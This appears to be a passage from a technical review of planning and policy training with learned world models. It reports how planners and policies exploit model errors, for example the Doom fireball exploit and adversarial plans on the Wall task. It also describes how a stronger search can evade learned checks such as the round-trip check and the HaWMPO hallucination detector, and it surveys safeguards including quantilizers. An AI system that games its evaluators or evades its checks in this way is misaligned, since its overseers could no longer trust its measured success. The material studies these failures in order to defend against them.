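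The simplest restraint on a learned planner is to keep every action within the range of the training data. Planners can select actions much larger than an expert's. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) shows a trace from the T-block task in which CEM found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 for an expert's own actions. The plan's largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest.

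Tian and colleagues clipped every action that CEM sampled. On Wall, where the planner exploited the labeling fault with actions that were too large, clipping lowered the adversarial rate (the share of solved problems that the final plan loses) from 52% to 37%. On Cube the rate stayed at 16%, because the adversarial plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. On TwoRoom clipping nearly eliminated the lost problems but also lowered success from 77% to 70%. A stronger search can easily find bad plans within the clipping limits, because they restrict single actions but not how those actions are combined.

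Early stopping ends the search before the world model's errors dominate the ranking of plans. Tian and colleagues chose the stopping iteration using a separate set of problems, and success on Wall rose from 39% to 56%. No other fixed stopping point did better, but for 82% of the problems, the search had found a working plan in at least one iteration. The search finds and loses working plans at different iterations on different problems, so a single stopping point misses many of them.

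A stopping point also applies to only one optimizer, so anyone who replaces CEM with a faster one has to choose the stopping point again. Pham and Bera plan with L-BFGS, a gradient method that estimates the curvature of the cost from successive gradients, so it needs few iterations. Their average success rate over four tasks was 94.0% after 5 iterations, 96.5% after 10 and 91.0% after 20. On Reacher, it fell from 92% after 10 iterations to 78% after 20, with 50 attempts per setting.

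### Staying near familiar trajectories

A limit on whole trajectories can exclude combinations that clipping allows. In 2019 work that Tian and colleagues discuss, Boney and colleagues saw the same divergence in a model that predicted physical states. As planning went on, the true return fell while the predicted return stayed high. To address this, they used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded sequences of states and actions. It leaves familiar sequences almost unchanged but alters unfamiliar ones, so they penalized the planner for the difference between the autoencoder's input and output.

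Using an autoencoder to keep the search close to the training data gives the planner a second learned function to exploit. A thorough search can find sequences that the autoencoder wrongly leaves unchanged. A sequence close to the data can also fail because of a small difference, such as a gripper that closes slightly too early.

A trained policy can keep the planner more strictly to familiar actions by supplying all the candidates. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. At every control step, this policy proposed eight action sequences. The world model predicted the outcome of each, and the robot executed the first step of the best one. Success on 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% for the policy alone to 77%, and no task got worse. On seven tasks with room for improvement,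 scoring the proposals with the world model produced 82% of the gain expected from scoring them with the simulator.

The setup depended on the policy and on nearby subgoals from an expert's run. Success rose from 25% to 49% for variants of familiar objects, but stayed near zero for new objects or motions because none of the policy's proposals were good. Increasing the number of proposals helped only up to 16. The planner cannot refine the proposals, so a larger search can only draw more of them, which increases the chance of drawing harmful plans that the policy proposes very rarely.

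### Raising the cost where the model failed

A designer can also penalize actions whose outcomes the model has already mispredicted. Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020) do this with CMAX, an algorithm they present in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*. After the robot executes an action, CMAX compares the result with the model's prediction. If they differ, CMAX leaves the model's dynamics unchanged but raises the cost of that action in that state to the number of states in the problem. An ordinary step costs at most 1, so the penalty is at least as large as the cost of visiting every state once. In continuous spaces, CMAX also raises the cost of the same action in all states within a set distance.

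In one test, a robot arm had to carry a dumbbell past an obstacle, but its model represented the dumbbell as a light block. The planned path went over the obstacle, but the arm could not lift the dumbbell that high. After CMAX penalized the upward moves, the planner found a path behind the obstacle. That path took 36 steps, compared with 26 for carrying a light block over the top. In a simulated pushing task with obstacles missing from the model, CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, almost as many as a planner whose model included the obstacles (17). A planner that used a neural network to learn corrections to the model during the task succeeded in only 3.

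Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the goal within n² steps in a problem with n states. The proof assumes that the robot's initial estimates of the remaining cost are not too high and that a route without known errors always remains. The second assumption can fail as penalties accumulate. Vemula's *Inaccurate Models and How to Use Them* reports an experiment in which a robot arm using CMAX repeated a pick-and-place task with a heavy object. Its success rate fell from 100% in the first repetition to 60% in the fifth and 20% in the twentieth.

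The successor method, CMAX++, replaces the fixed penalty with an estimate of the mispredicted action's true cost, learned from experience. In the twentieth repetition it still succeeded every time, and its average number of steps had fallen from 17 to 10.8. Its guarantee in *CMAX++* (2020) requires an optimistic model, one that never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. The planner corrects optimistic errors by trying the routes that look too good and learning their true cost. If the model is wrongly pessimistic about a good route, the planner may never try it.

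A stronger search cannot remove a penalty based on a real failure, but it can find another model error that the robot has not yet encountered. The number of these errors is limited in a grid but may not be in a continuous latent space, and the robot discovers each one only by failing on the plant. Vemula and colleagues also assume that the robot can reach the goal from every state, so their guarantees do not cover falls or breakages.

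### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' round-trip check looks for errors before execution. A plan contains the actions that supposedly cause the predicted states, so a second network can infer actions from those states and compare them with the planned ones. For a model that predicts one latent state per block of five actions, the check works as follows:

1. Before planning, the designer trains a small network g on recorded data. It receives two consecutive latent states and predicts the sum of the five actions between them.
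2. During the search, the world model predicts the latent states ẑ₀, ẑ₁, …, ẑ_H for each candidate plan as usual.
3. The network g reads a summed action back from every pair of consecutive predicted states.
4. The planner computes the average squared disagreement r with the planned sums s(a_t):

   r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖²

5. It ranks the candidates by ĉ + λr, where ĉ is the ordinary predicted cost.

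The weight is λ = β · σ(ĉ)/σ(r), where σ is the standard deviation over the current candidates. This puts the two terms on the same scale and leaves the designer only β to tune. The network g has at most 4.3% as many parameters as the world model's predictor. It trains in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time.

The check uses the sum of the actions because two latent states often do not determine the individual actions between them. Five moves of 1 and a move of 5 followed by four pauses both sum to 5 and can end in the same place. A network that has to predict each action would output 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 in both cases and give the second plan a squared error of 20, though nothing is wrong with that plan. On TwoRoom, a network trained on the sums explained 96% of their variance, while one trained on individual actions did no better than always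 predicting the average.

The check only has to change how plans are ranked, not identify every adversarial plan. Suppose the model predicts a cost of 2 for a plan that fails and 5 for one that works, with disagreements of 0.9 and 0.2. If the planner adds λ times the disagreement to each predicted cost, the working plan ranks higher once λ exceeds 3/0.7, or about 4.3. If the failing plan had the smaller disagreement, no positive λ would change the ranking.

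The table gives the success rate of CEM's final plan in percent, without replanning:

| Safeguard | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| Clipping | 52 | 61 | 70 |
| Early stopping | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| Penalty on ensemble disagreement | 61 | not reported | not reported |
| Reading back single actions | 64 | 71 | 78 |
| Round-trip check | 76 | 79 | 81 |

On Wall, the check lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It also helped other planners, raising MPPI's success with JEPA-WM on Wall from 56% to 94%. With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 70% to 81% but barely changed it on Wall (from 88% to 89%), where the standard procedure already stops each search after 10 iterations.

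#### Where it does not help

Planners that lose few plans get no significant gain from the check and sometimes do worse with it. On PushT, success fell from 82% to 81% with LeWM, from 92% to 88% with DINO-WM and from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM. On PointMaze, it fell from 100% to 92%. Across 14 settings, the gain rose with the adversarial rate (a rank correlation of 0.85), so Tian and colleagues recommend measuring that rate first and not adding the check to planners where it is low.

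PushT may also be a poor fit for the method. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) trains world models to preserve the information that identifies the action behind each transition, and finds this signal limited on PushT, where actions control the relevant state only weakly. An action moves the pusher directly but moves the block only on contact, so a network can identify the action correctly even if the block's predicted position is wrong. On PointMaze, the actions are forces on a rolling ball, whose effect depends on their timing as well as their sum.

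#### What a longer search does to it

Tian and colleagues also doubled the search to 60 iterations. On Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, still far above plain CEM's 28%. A longer search evidently finds plans that pass the check but still fail. On Cube and TwoRoom, success with the check hardly changed.

A bad plan can pass the check in two ways. First, the network g makes errors, and the search can find predicted states for which g happens to return the planned sum. Second, the predicted motion can match the summed actions and still be impossible, as when the model predicts that an agent moves through a wall at the right speed. Researchers who built detectors for adversarial images found that attacks designed against a detector could bypass it, and a planner that minimizes r searches in the same way. A designer who adopts the check should therefore repeat the test for exploitation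 with the check on and several times the usual search budget.

### Checking every action, or the goal twice

The round-trip check builds on *ACID*, which Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) introduced a few months earlier. ACID infers the action behind each predicted transition and adds the mismatch between the inferred and planned actions to the planning cost. It improved planning with four world models on six tasks, including visual navigation and handling deformable objects, and matched the ordinary planner's accuracy with much less computation. If the world model predicts one state per action, ACID and the round-trip check compare the same quantity.

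The two targets differ when one predicted state covers several actions. Tian and colleagues tested ACID's target with their own network (the table's row for single actions). Raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 1 lowered success on Wall from 64% to 52% with this target, but raised it from 72% to 76% with the summed version. The states do not determine the individual actions, so a heavier penalty on those actions steers the planner away from good plans. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) applies the same idea to models that generate an action sequence and a video of its outcome together. It infers the arm's motion and the gripper commands from the generated video and ranks candidates by how well these match the generated actions.

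Pham and Bera's planner, LEAP, checks the end of the plan instead of the transitions. A small decoder, trained on 9,000 examples, translates latent states into a numerical description of the scene, such as positions. The total cost is

squared latent distance to the goal + 10 × decoded distance to the goal

with the decoded distance averaged over the last two predicted states. A plan that looks right in latent space but decodes to the wrong position gets a high cost. LEAP starts its search from the output of a trained policy, refines the plan with L-BFGS, and clips the actions to the permitted range afterwards. It then computes the cost again, so that it compares plans it can execute.

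With LeWM on four tasks, LEAP raised the average success rate from 77.5% for CEM to 94.8%. Cube improved most, from 62% to 100%. In a separate comparison with 50 attempts per task, CEM reached 77.0%, LEAP without the decoder 91.0% and the complete LEAP 96.5%. The better starting point, the different optimizer and the clipping together account for 14 of the 19.5 percentage points gained, and the second goal check accounts for the rest. On Cube, CEM had failed to solve 48 of Tian and colleagues' 200 problems at any iteration, so a better starting point had room to help.

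The decoder corrects a cost function that fails to distinguish different scenes, but it cannot detect a wrong prediction, because both distances use the same predicted state. If the model wrongly predicts that the cube will reach its target, even a perfect decoder will show the cube there. A stronger search can therefore make both distances small and still fail, which may be why 20 iterations of L-BFGS did worse than 10. LEAP also needs the goal as numbers, which a robot with only a goal image does not have.

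### Quantilizers

All the planners above choose the plan with the best score, whatever the score includes. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced, instead chooses at random among high-scoring actions. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people already trust, such as human demonstrations, ranks the actions by predicted value, and draws one from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the demonstrations, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimizer restricted to what the demonstrators might do.

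Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. If the base distribution gives action a the probability D(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any harm h(a) that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

Suppose 1,000 recorded plans are equally likely, and one of them would do 100 units of harm that the model does not predict. A plan drawn at random has an expected harm of 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws at random from the 100 plans that the model rates highest. If the harmful plan is among them, the quantilizer has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, so the expected harm is at most 1. An optimizer might choose the harmful plan every time, which would make the expected harm 100.

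The choice of q trades this risk against predicted value. If the predicted values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in the same units as the harm, the figures are:

| q | Average predicted value | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 |

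Going from q = 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.9 to the predicted value but 9 to the possible harm.

This bound holds however the model ranks the plans, even if it rates every harmful plan highest, so more computation doesn't weaken it. Penalizing the agent for departing from the demonstrations does not provide this protection. *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent that maximizes a mixture of reward and similarity to the demonstrations still tends to settle on one fixed action, and that action may carry all the hidden harm.

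Choosing the best of N random proposals has a similar bound, since any given plan is at most N times as likely to be chosen as under the base distribution. Alrasheed and colleagues' setup picks among eight proposals, so a harmful one becomes at most eight times as likely at each decision.

#### What the bound needs

The base distribution has to be safe on average, but rare harms are hard to rule out. It takes about 3,000 records, all harmless, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 plan in 1,000 does damage. The agent must also draw from the real base distribution. Usually it has only a network trained to imitate the demonstrations, and the bound does not cover that network's errors.

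Plans that turn out better than predicted must not offset harmful ones in the average error. If one demonstrated plan turns out 100 units better than predicted and another 100 units worse, the average error is zero, but the top fraction may contain only the worse one. Carey shows that if errors in both directions can be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

The bound also applies to only one draw. If the agent quantilizes each of five action blocks separately with q = 0.1, a harmful combination can become up to 10⁵ times as likely as in the demonstrations. Ranking whole plans avoids this compounding within a single plan. But an agent that replans often still makes many draws, and its earlier choices can bring it into states where the demonstrations provide little evidence about what is safe.

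Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty rewards, and in all three they outscored the ordinary optimizer on the true objective. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory provided a guarantee for only one of those two, a pinball game, so the practical benefit depends on more than the bound. According to Carey, researchers had independently arrived at the same method in 2017 for planning in learned world models, but did not analyze in much detail why it works.

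## Training a policy inside the model

The safeguards described so far limit a search that lasts for one decision. CEM compares 9,000 candidates, returns a plan, and starts again from the next observation. Training a policy inside a model is a much longer search, in which each update builds on the last. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used about 8,000 updates and 100 million samples to train one robot policy in a physics simulator (*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*). If an error in the model makes a useless action appear to earn high reward, every update whose samples include the error makes the action more likely.

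Long training averages out some errors, because a policy has to succeed from many starting states and under many random outcomes, and a fluke in one rollout contributes little. But training also selects for policies that exploit systematic errors, since these raise the predicted reward every time. The finished policy then repeats the exploit wherever similar observations occur, usually without a planner that could reconsider the action.

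### The fireball exploit

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent on a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. From 10,000 games of random play, they trained one network to compress each frame to 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a linear policy with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model.

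In early experiments, the agent found movements that kept the monsters from firing any shots during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. These movements have no such effect in the real game. The policy took the model's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Keeping the policy small does not prevent this kind of exploit, since this one had only 1,088 parameters.

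Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. The model outputs a probability distribution over the next latent state, and a temperature setting controls how widely the samples from it vary. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran it 100 times in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
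| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the game, so the two policies with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. Exploitation is only part of the reason. At a temperature of 0.10, the model nearly always produces its most likely outcome, and the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. Every policy gets a nearly perfect score, so training can't use the scores to pick out better policies. At 1.15, the model is harder than the game, and the policy does better in the game than in the model. At 1.30, the model is so unpredictable that the agent learns less, though its scores in the game vary much less from run to run.

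The designer could not have chosen the best temperature from scores in the model, because the policy that scored highest there did worst in the real environment. As with the weight of an uncertainty penalty, the designer has to find the right temperature by testing policies in the real environment.

### Randomized simulators

Roboticists had already learned to add noise to hand-built simulators. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in a simulator with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. Behavior carried over to the robot very well when the noise was realistic, although the researchers judged the match by eye. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* adds that if the simulator's noise cannot match the robot's, too much is better than too little,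 because learning algorithms may exploit spurious regularities. According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi went further in 1997 and proposed slightly randomizing the aspects of a simulator that have a basis in reality and completely randomizing those that do not.

Domain randomization applies this idea to neural networks. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimeters. They argue that with enough variety in training, the real world may look like another variation.

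Peng and colleagues instead randomized the physics when training a policy to push a puck to a target with a robot arm. At the start of each simulated episode, they drew new values for up to 95 parameters, including friction, joint damping and the mass of each part of the arm, which ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value. On the real arm, a policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 trials. With randomization, the same kind of network succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with memory succeeded in 89% of 28. Most of the parameters stay fixed during an episode, so a policy with memory can infer them from how the arm and puck respond.

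Leaving out some of the variations cut success on the real arm from 89% to 29% with a fixed time between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise. Varying the time between actions imitates the controller's latency, so the drop to 29% fits control engineers' experience that an unmodeled delay can ruin an otherwise good controller.

The randomized simulators form an uncertainty set, but training maximizes the average return over that set, not the worst-case return. A learned world model lacks the explicit simulator parameters that this randomization varies. Raising the sampling temperature randomizes all of the model's predictions anew at every step, so a policy with memory has nothing lasting to infer. Switching between ensemble members is more selective, but it varies only the predictions on which the members disagree.

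### Short rollouts from real states

The agent in the Doom experiment practiced in rollouts of up to 2,100 steps, which gave errors plenty of time to compound. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the model only for short stretches:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores every transition.
2. An ensemble of networks trains on the stored transitions.
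3. The algorithm draws real states from the store and rolls out the current policy for k steps from each, using a randomly chosen member of the ensemble at every step.
4. The policy trains on these predicted transitions, with 20 to 40 updates for each real step.

A second network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond the last predicted step, so a policy can learn a 1,000-step task from one-step rollouts.

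The best k depends on two quantities. Let ε_π be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities since it collected the data, and ε_m the model's error under the current policy, both measured as shares of probability. If rewards are at most 1 and h is the effective horizon for a discount factor γ, Janner and colleagues' bound on how far the real return can fall below the return in the branched rollouts simplifies to

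2h(hγᵏε_π + kε_m)

The policy-change term in the bound shrinks as rollouts get longer, because more of each rollout reflects the current policy. The model-error term grows as errors accumulate. After k steps, another step improves the bound only if γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m, where γ is the discount factor, ε_π is the policy change and ε_m is the model error. With γ = 0.99 and a policy change of 10%, the best rollout length is 69 steps for a model error of 5%, 11 steps for 9%, and zero for 10% or more.

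These numbers illustrate the tradeoff, but the bound is too loose to guarantee any return. At 69 steps, it allows a loss of about 1,690 when the largest possible return is 100. Without measuring the model's error under the new policy, we have to assume the worst case, ε_m + 2ε_π, where ε_m is now the error under the old policy. The best length is then always zero. Janner and colleagues justified using the model at all by measuring how its error grew as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data.

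In the experiments, short rollouts worked very well. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. On the hopping robot, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but keeping them at one step throughout still gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

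Later versions keep the principle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes implementations that train the policy on 5 to 20 predicted transitions for each real one. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed schedule with rollouts that adapt to where the model seems reliable.

### Robot policies trained in video models

Vision-language-action policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations. Several groups now improve them by reinforcement learning inside a video world model. The policy outputs a block of actions, the model generates the resulting frames, and another network detects whether the task has succeeded. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares rollouts within a group and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. GRPO uses no critic, so rollouts generally have to continue until the task succeeds or fails, which makes them long again, as MBPO's were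 not.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show what can go wrong. Their example is a grasp that succeeds in the generated video and fails when the real robot executes the same actions. The judging network counts the imagined grasp as a success, and the update reinforces a movement that does not work. WoVR has three remedies:

- **A more stable model.** Every prediction starts from the first frame of the episode as well as the most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. During training, the recent frames contain some added noise, so the model learns to continue from imperfect images.
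- **Rollouts that start near critical states.** Some rollouts begin from recorded frames shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail. The model then has to predict only the decisive part of the task, much as in MBPO.
- **A refreshed model.** After a first stage of training, the improved policy collects new trajectories, and the model trains on them before the second stage. This is the same cycle as in iterative identification, with a single repetition.

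Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks. The starting policy had learned from one demonstration per task. Each training method could then use 2,500 further trajectories per suite from the benchmark's own simulator, which serves as the real environment here. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
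|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without a world model | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO, an earlier world-model method | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

WMPO brought no gain on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate. When the starting policy had learned from the full set of demonstrations, it had less room to improve, and WoVR raised the average from 88.1% to 96.0%.

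Refreshing the model helped more than starting near critical states. On Spatial and Object, WoVR averaged 82.5%, which fell to 79.7% without the starts near critical states and to 77.5% without the refresh. The model that wasn't refreshed had trained on just as many trajectories, but all of them came from the original policy, so data from the improved policy helped more than extra data from the original one. WMPO averaged 66.6% on these two suites, so WoVR keeps most of its lead when either remedy is removed. Its more stable model probably explains much of the remaining lead, but Jiang and colleagues tested the model's features only for their effect on video quality, not on the policy.

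The gains carried over to physical robots. Over three tasks with 30 trials each, the success rate on a Franka arm rose from 51% to 80%, compared with 64% for WMPO. On a less precise arm, it rose from 16% to 29%, compared with 19% for WMPO.

#### Giving unreliable rollouts less weight

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the model as it is and reduce the reward where its predictions look wrong. A detector network receives eight predicted frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout, and outputs a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. It learned this from predicted clips whose real continuation was on record. The reward R becomes

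(1 − αH) · R

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α at most 1, an imagined success never scores below a failure, whereas the penalties subtracted in offline learning can make it best to end an episode at once.

On three LIBERO suites, HaWMPO averaged 63.7%, against 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the refresh. This is weak evidence that HaWMPO improves on WoVR, because the reproduced baseline did much worse than Jiang and colleagues report. It averaged 59.4% on Spatial and Object, while they report at least 75.8% without the refresh, starting from a policy of about the same quality. The right α also varied between suites. Setting it to 0.3 raised success on Spatial by 8 points but lowered it by 2.4 on Goal, where 1 worked better. On a physical robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the original policy in 27, too few trials to tell the methods apart.

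In a separate test on 50 human-labeled clips, the detector separated hallucinated from faithful predictions with an AUROC of 0.94. A measure of image quality alone reached 0.31, worse than chance, so a sharp picture doesn't indicate a correct prediction. However, the clips came from recorded trajectories. During training, the policy earns more reward for actions that lower H, so it may learn to produce errors that the detector misses, just as a planner can find bad plans that pass the round-trip check.

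#### A video model against a conventional simulator

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, compared a video model trained on real robot recordings with a software simulator of the same robot. They trained one policy in each and ran both on the real robot, 50 times per task. Success rates are in percent:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Trained in the simulator | Trained in the video model |
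|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant into the sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant into the basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

The policy trained in the video model outperformed the one trained in the simulator on three of the four tasks, even though it had not practiced these tasks and the simulator included copies of these exact scenes. However, the two policies were trained with different rewards. Sharma and colleagues had to reward partial progress in the simulator because the starting policy so rarely completed a task there, while in the generated videos they rewarded complete success, as judged by a vision-language model.

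Imitating successful imagined rollouts was much less effective than reinforcement learning. When Sharma and colleagues added these rollouts to the demonstrations and trained the policy to copy them, average success rose only from 28.5% to 29%. They suggest that imitation is more vulnerable to hallucinations and to wrong verdicts from the judge.

They also continued training from the first image of each test scene. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but performance on other tasks generally fell. A refresh with about 100 real trajectories per task raised the success rate of the policy trained in the video model to 95% on the same task.

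### Imagined success and real success

A high final success rate shows that a policy works, but not how much of its imagined success was false. Measuring that requires scores from both inside and outside the model, which Ha and Schmidhuber reported at every temperature. Janner and colleagues made the same comparison for MBPO. The model's predicted return closely matched the real return on the hopping robot and tended to be too low on other tasks, whereas exploitation would make it too high.

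Jiang and colleagues tracked the policy's success rates in the world model and in the benchmark during training. Before they refreshed the world model, success in it could keep rising while success in the benchmark lagged behind. After the refresh, the two rates were closer together. A developer who can run such tests during training can treat a widening gap as the signal to stop and refresh the model.

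The main results of HaWMPO and World-Gymnast are final success rates. Chen and colleagues tested their detector against human labels but did not report whether it narrowed the gap between imagined and real success. The best-known result of Dreamer 4, a 2025 agent from the Dreamer family, also measures final success. The agent learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by training inside a world model fitted to recorded play, without practicing in the game itself. This is strong evidence that skills learned in a model can transfer, but it does not show how much performance was lost in the transfer.

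Sharma and colleagues measured some of World-Gymnast's other gains only inside a learned world model. Adding distracting objects, new instructions or more tasks to the training raised success there from 74% to between 78% and 81%, but that increase could come from better skills or from better exploitation of the model.

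## Correcting errors by replanning and feedback

Some model error remains when the agent starts to act, whatever the designer does beforehand. Feedback can correct part of it, because the agent measures what its actions did and adjusts the next ones. Feedback works with surprisingly poor models, but it corrects only errors that the sensors detect, and only after those errors have had some effect.

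### A model with the wrong gain

Suppose a model predicts that the output equals the input, y = u, but the plant gives y = g·u. To reach a target of 1, the planner applies u = 1, and the output is g. Replanning with the same model doesn't correct the error, because the planner applies u = 1 every time. If g is 0.5, the output stays at 0.5.

Now let the controller add the last prediction error to its next prediction. After the first step that error is −0.5, so the corrected model predicts y = u − 0.5. The controller applies u = 1.5 and the output rises to 0.75. In general,

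next input = last input + (1 − last output)

and each step multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − g:

| True gain g | Factor 1 − g | First four outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.50, 0.75, 1.13, 0.94 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.50, −1.25, 4.38, −4.06 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.50, −1.25, −2.38, −4.06 |

The output reaches the target for any gain g between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last error. If the controller applies only a fraction κ of each correction, the error is multiplied by 1 − κg each time. With κ = 0.4, the output therefore reaches the target for any positive gain below 5, though more slowly when the gain is small. If the gain is negative, every correction pushes the output farther from the target for any positive κ.

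Ordinary replanning has the same effect when actions add to the current state, as when an agent crosses a room. If an action u actually moves the agent by g·u and the planner tries to cover the whole remaining distance at each step, each step also multiplies that distance by 1 − g. Replanning can therefore compensate for many errors in how far an action moves the agent, including moderate versions of the labeling fault on Wall. But it leaves a steady error when the agent has to keep acting to hold its position. For example, an arm carrying a heavier weight than the model assumes will sag below its target, however often the planner replans from the sagging position.

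### Offset-free MPC

Offset-free MPC removes this steady error by estimating a disturbance that accounts for the difference between model and plant. The standard form, as in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020), adds a constant disturbance d to a linear model:

x′ = Ax + Bu + B_d·d

d′ = d

y = Cx + C_d·d

At every step, the controller does the following:

1. It compares the measured output with the predicted one and corrects its estimates of x and d by fixed multiples of the difference.
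2. It calculates the state and action at which the corrected model would hold the output at the target.
3. It plans a path to that state, executes the first action, and starts again.

*IMPACT* (2023) applies this procedure to position the rotor of an electric motor despite model mismatch and a constant disturbance at the input.

If the loop settles, the estimates have stopped changing, so the predicted output equals the measured one. The planner holds the predicted output at the target, so the measured output is also at the target, even if A, B and C are all somewhat wrong. This argument needs one disturbance for each measured output. With more disturbances, the measurements could not determine them all, and with fewer, the estimates could settle while some prediction error remained.

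The loop may not settle, as the gain example shows, and the guarantee also requires the disturbance to settle. *A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) states the guarantee for disturbances that approach a constant, including those that represent model mismatch. If a disturbance in the gain example instead grew by 0.1 per step, the output at g = 0.5 would stay 0.2 above the target.

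The method also works with models learned from data. *Handling plant-model mismatch in Koopman Lyapunov-based model predictive control* (2020) fits a linear model of a chemical reactor, using a larger set of variables computed from the reactor's state. This model is similar to a simple latent world model. With the disturbance estimate, concentration and temperature settled exactly at their targets despite the mismatch between the model and the reactor.

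A designer could add the last latent prediction error to a neural world model's next predictions in the same way. That would help only while the error stays roughly constant from step to step. When a gripper goes from moving freely to touching an object, the last error is a poor predictor of the next one.

### A matching output with the wrong slope

Offset-free MPC brings a plant to a given target but doesn't choose the target. In a chemical plant, real-time optimization does this by using a model to find the most profitable temperatures and flows, repeating the calculation as measurements arrive. In the traditional two-step method, the engineer adjusts the model's parameters until its output matches the plant's, then uses the adjusted model to find the best operating conditions.

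Suppose a plant with feed u produces an output of 2 + u, while the model assumes y = θu. The profit is y − u²/2, so the true optimum is u = 1, with a profit of 2.5. The plant's output at that point is 3, so the engineer sets θ = 3 to match. The adjusted model's best feed is u = θ, which moves the feed from the optimum to 3. Further rounds give feeds of 1.67, 2.20 and 1.91, and the feed settles at 2.

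There the model's output, 2 × 2, exactly matches the plant's output, 2 + 2. But the model predicts that one more unit of feed would add 2 to the output, when it would add only 1. The profit is 2.0, a fifth below the best possible, and measuring the output at this point again will never reveal the loss.

Chachuat, Srinivasan and Bonvin (2008) write in *Model Parameterization Tailored to Real-time Optimization* that under model mismatch it is "anybody's guess" whether and where this procedure converges. This is another case of objective mismatch, since a closer fit to the output need not lead to a better input. A world model retrained on its planner's own plans can have the same weakness.

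### Modifier adaptation

Modifier adaptation corrects the slope directly. It developed from work by P. D. Roberts in the late 1970s. At the current input u_k, the engineer estimates how the plant's profit changes with the input, subtracts the slope that the model predicts, and adds the difference λ to the optimization:

corrected profit(u) = model profit(u) + λ·(u − u_k)

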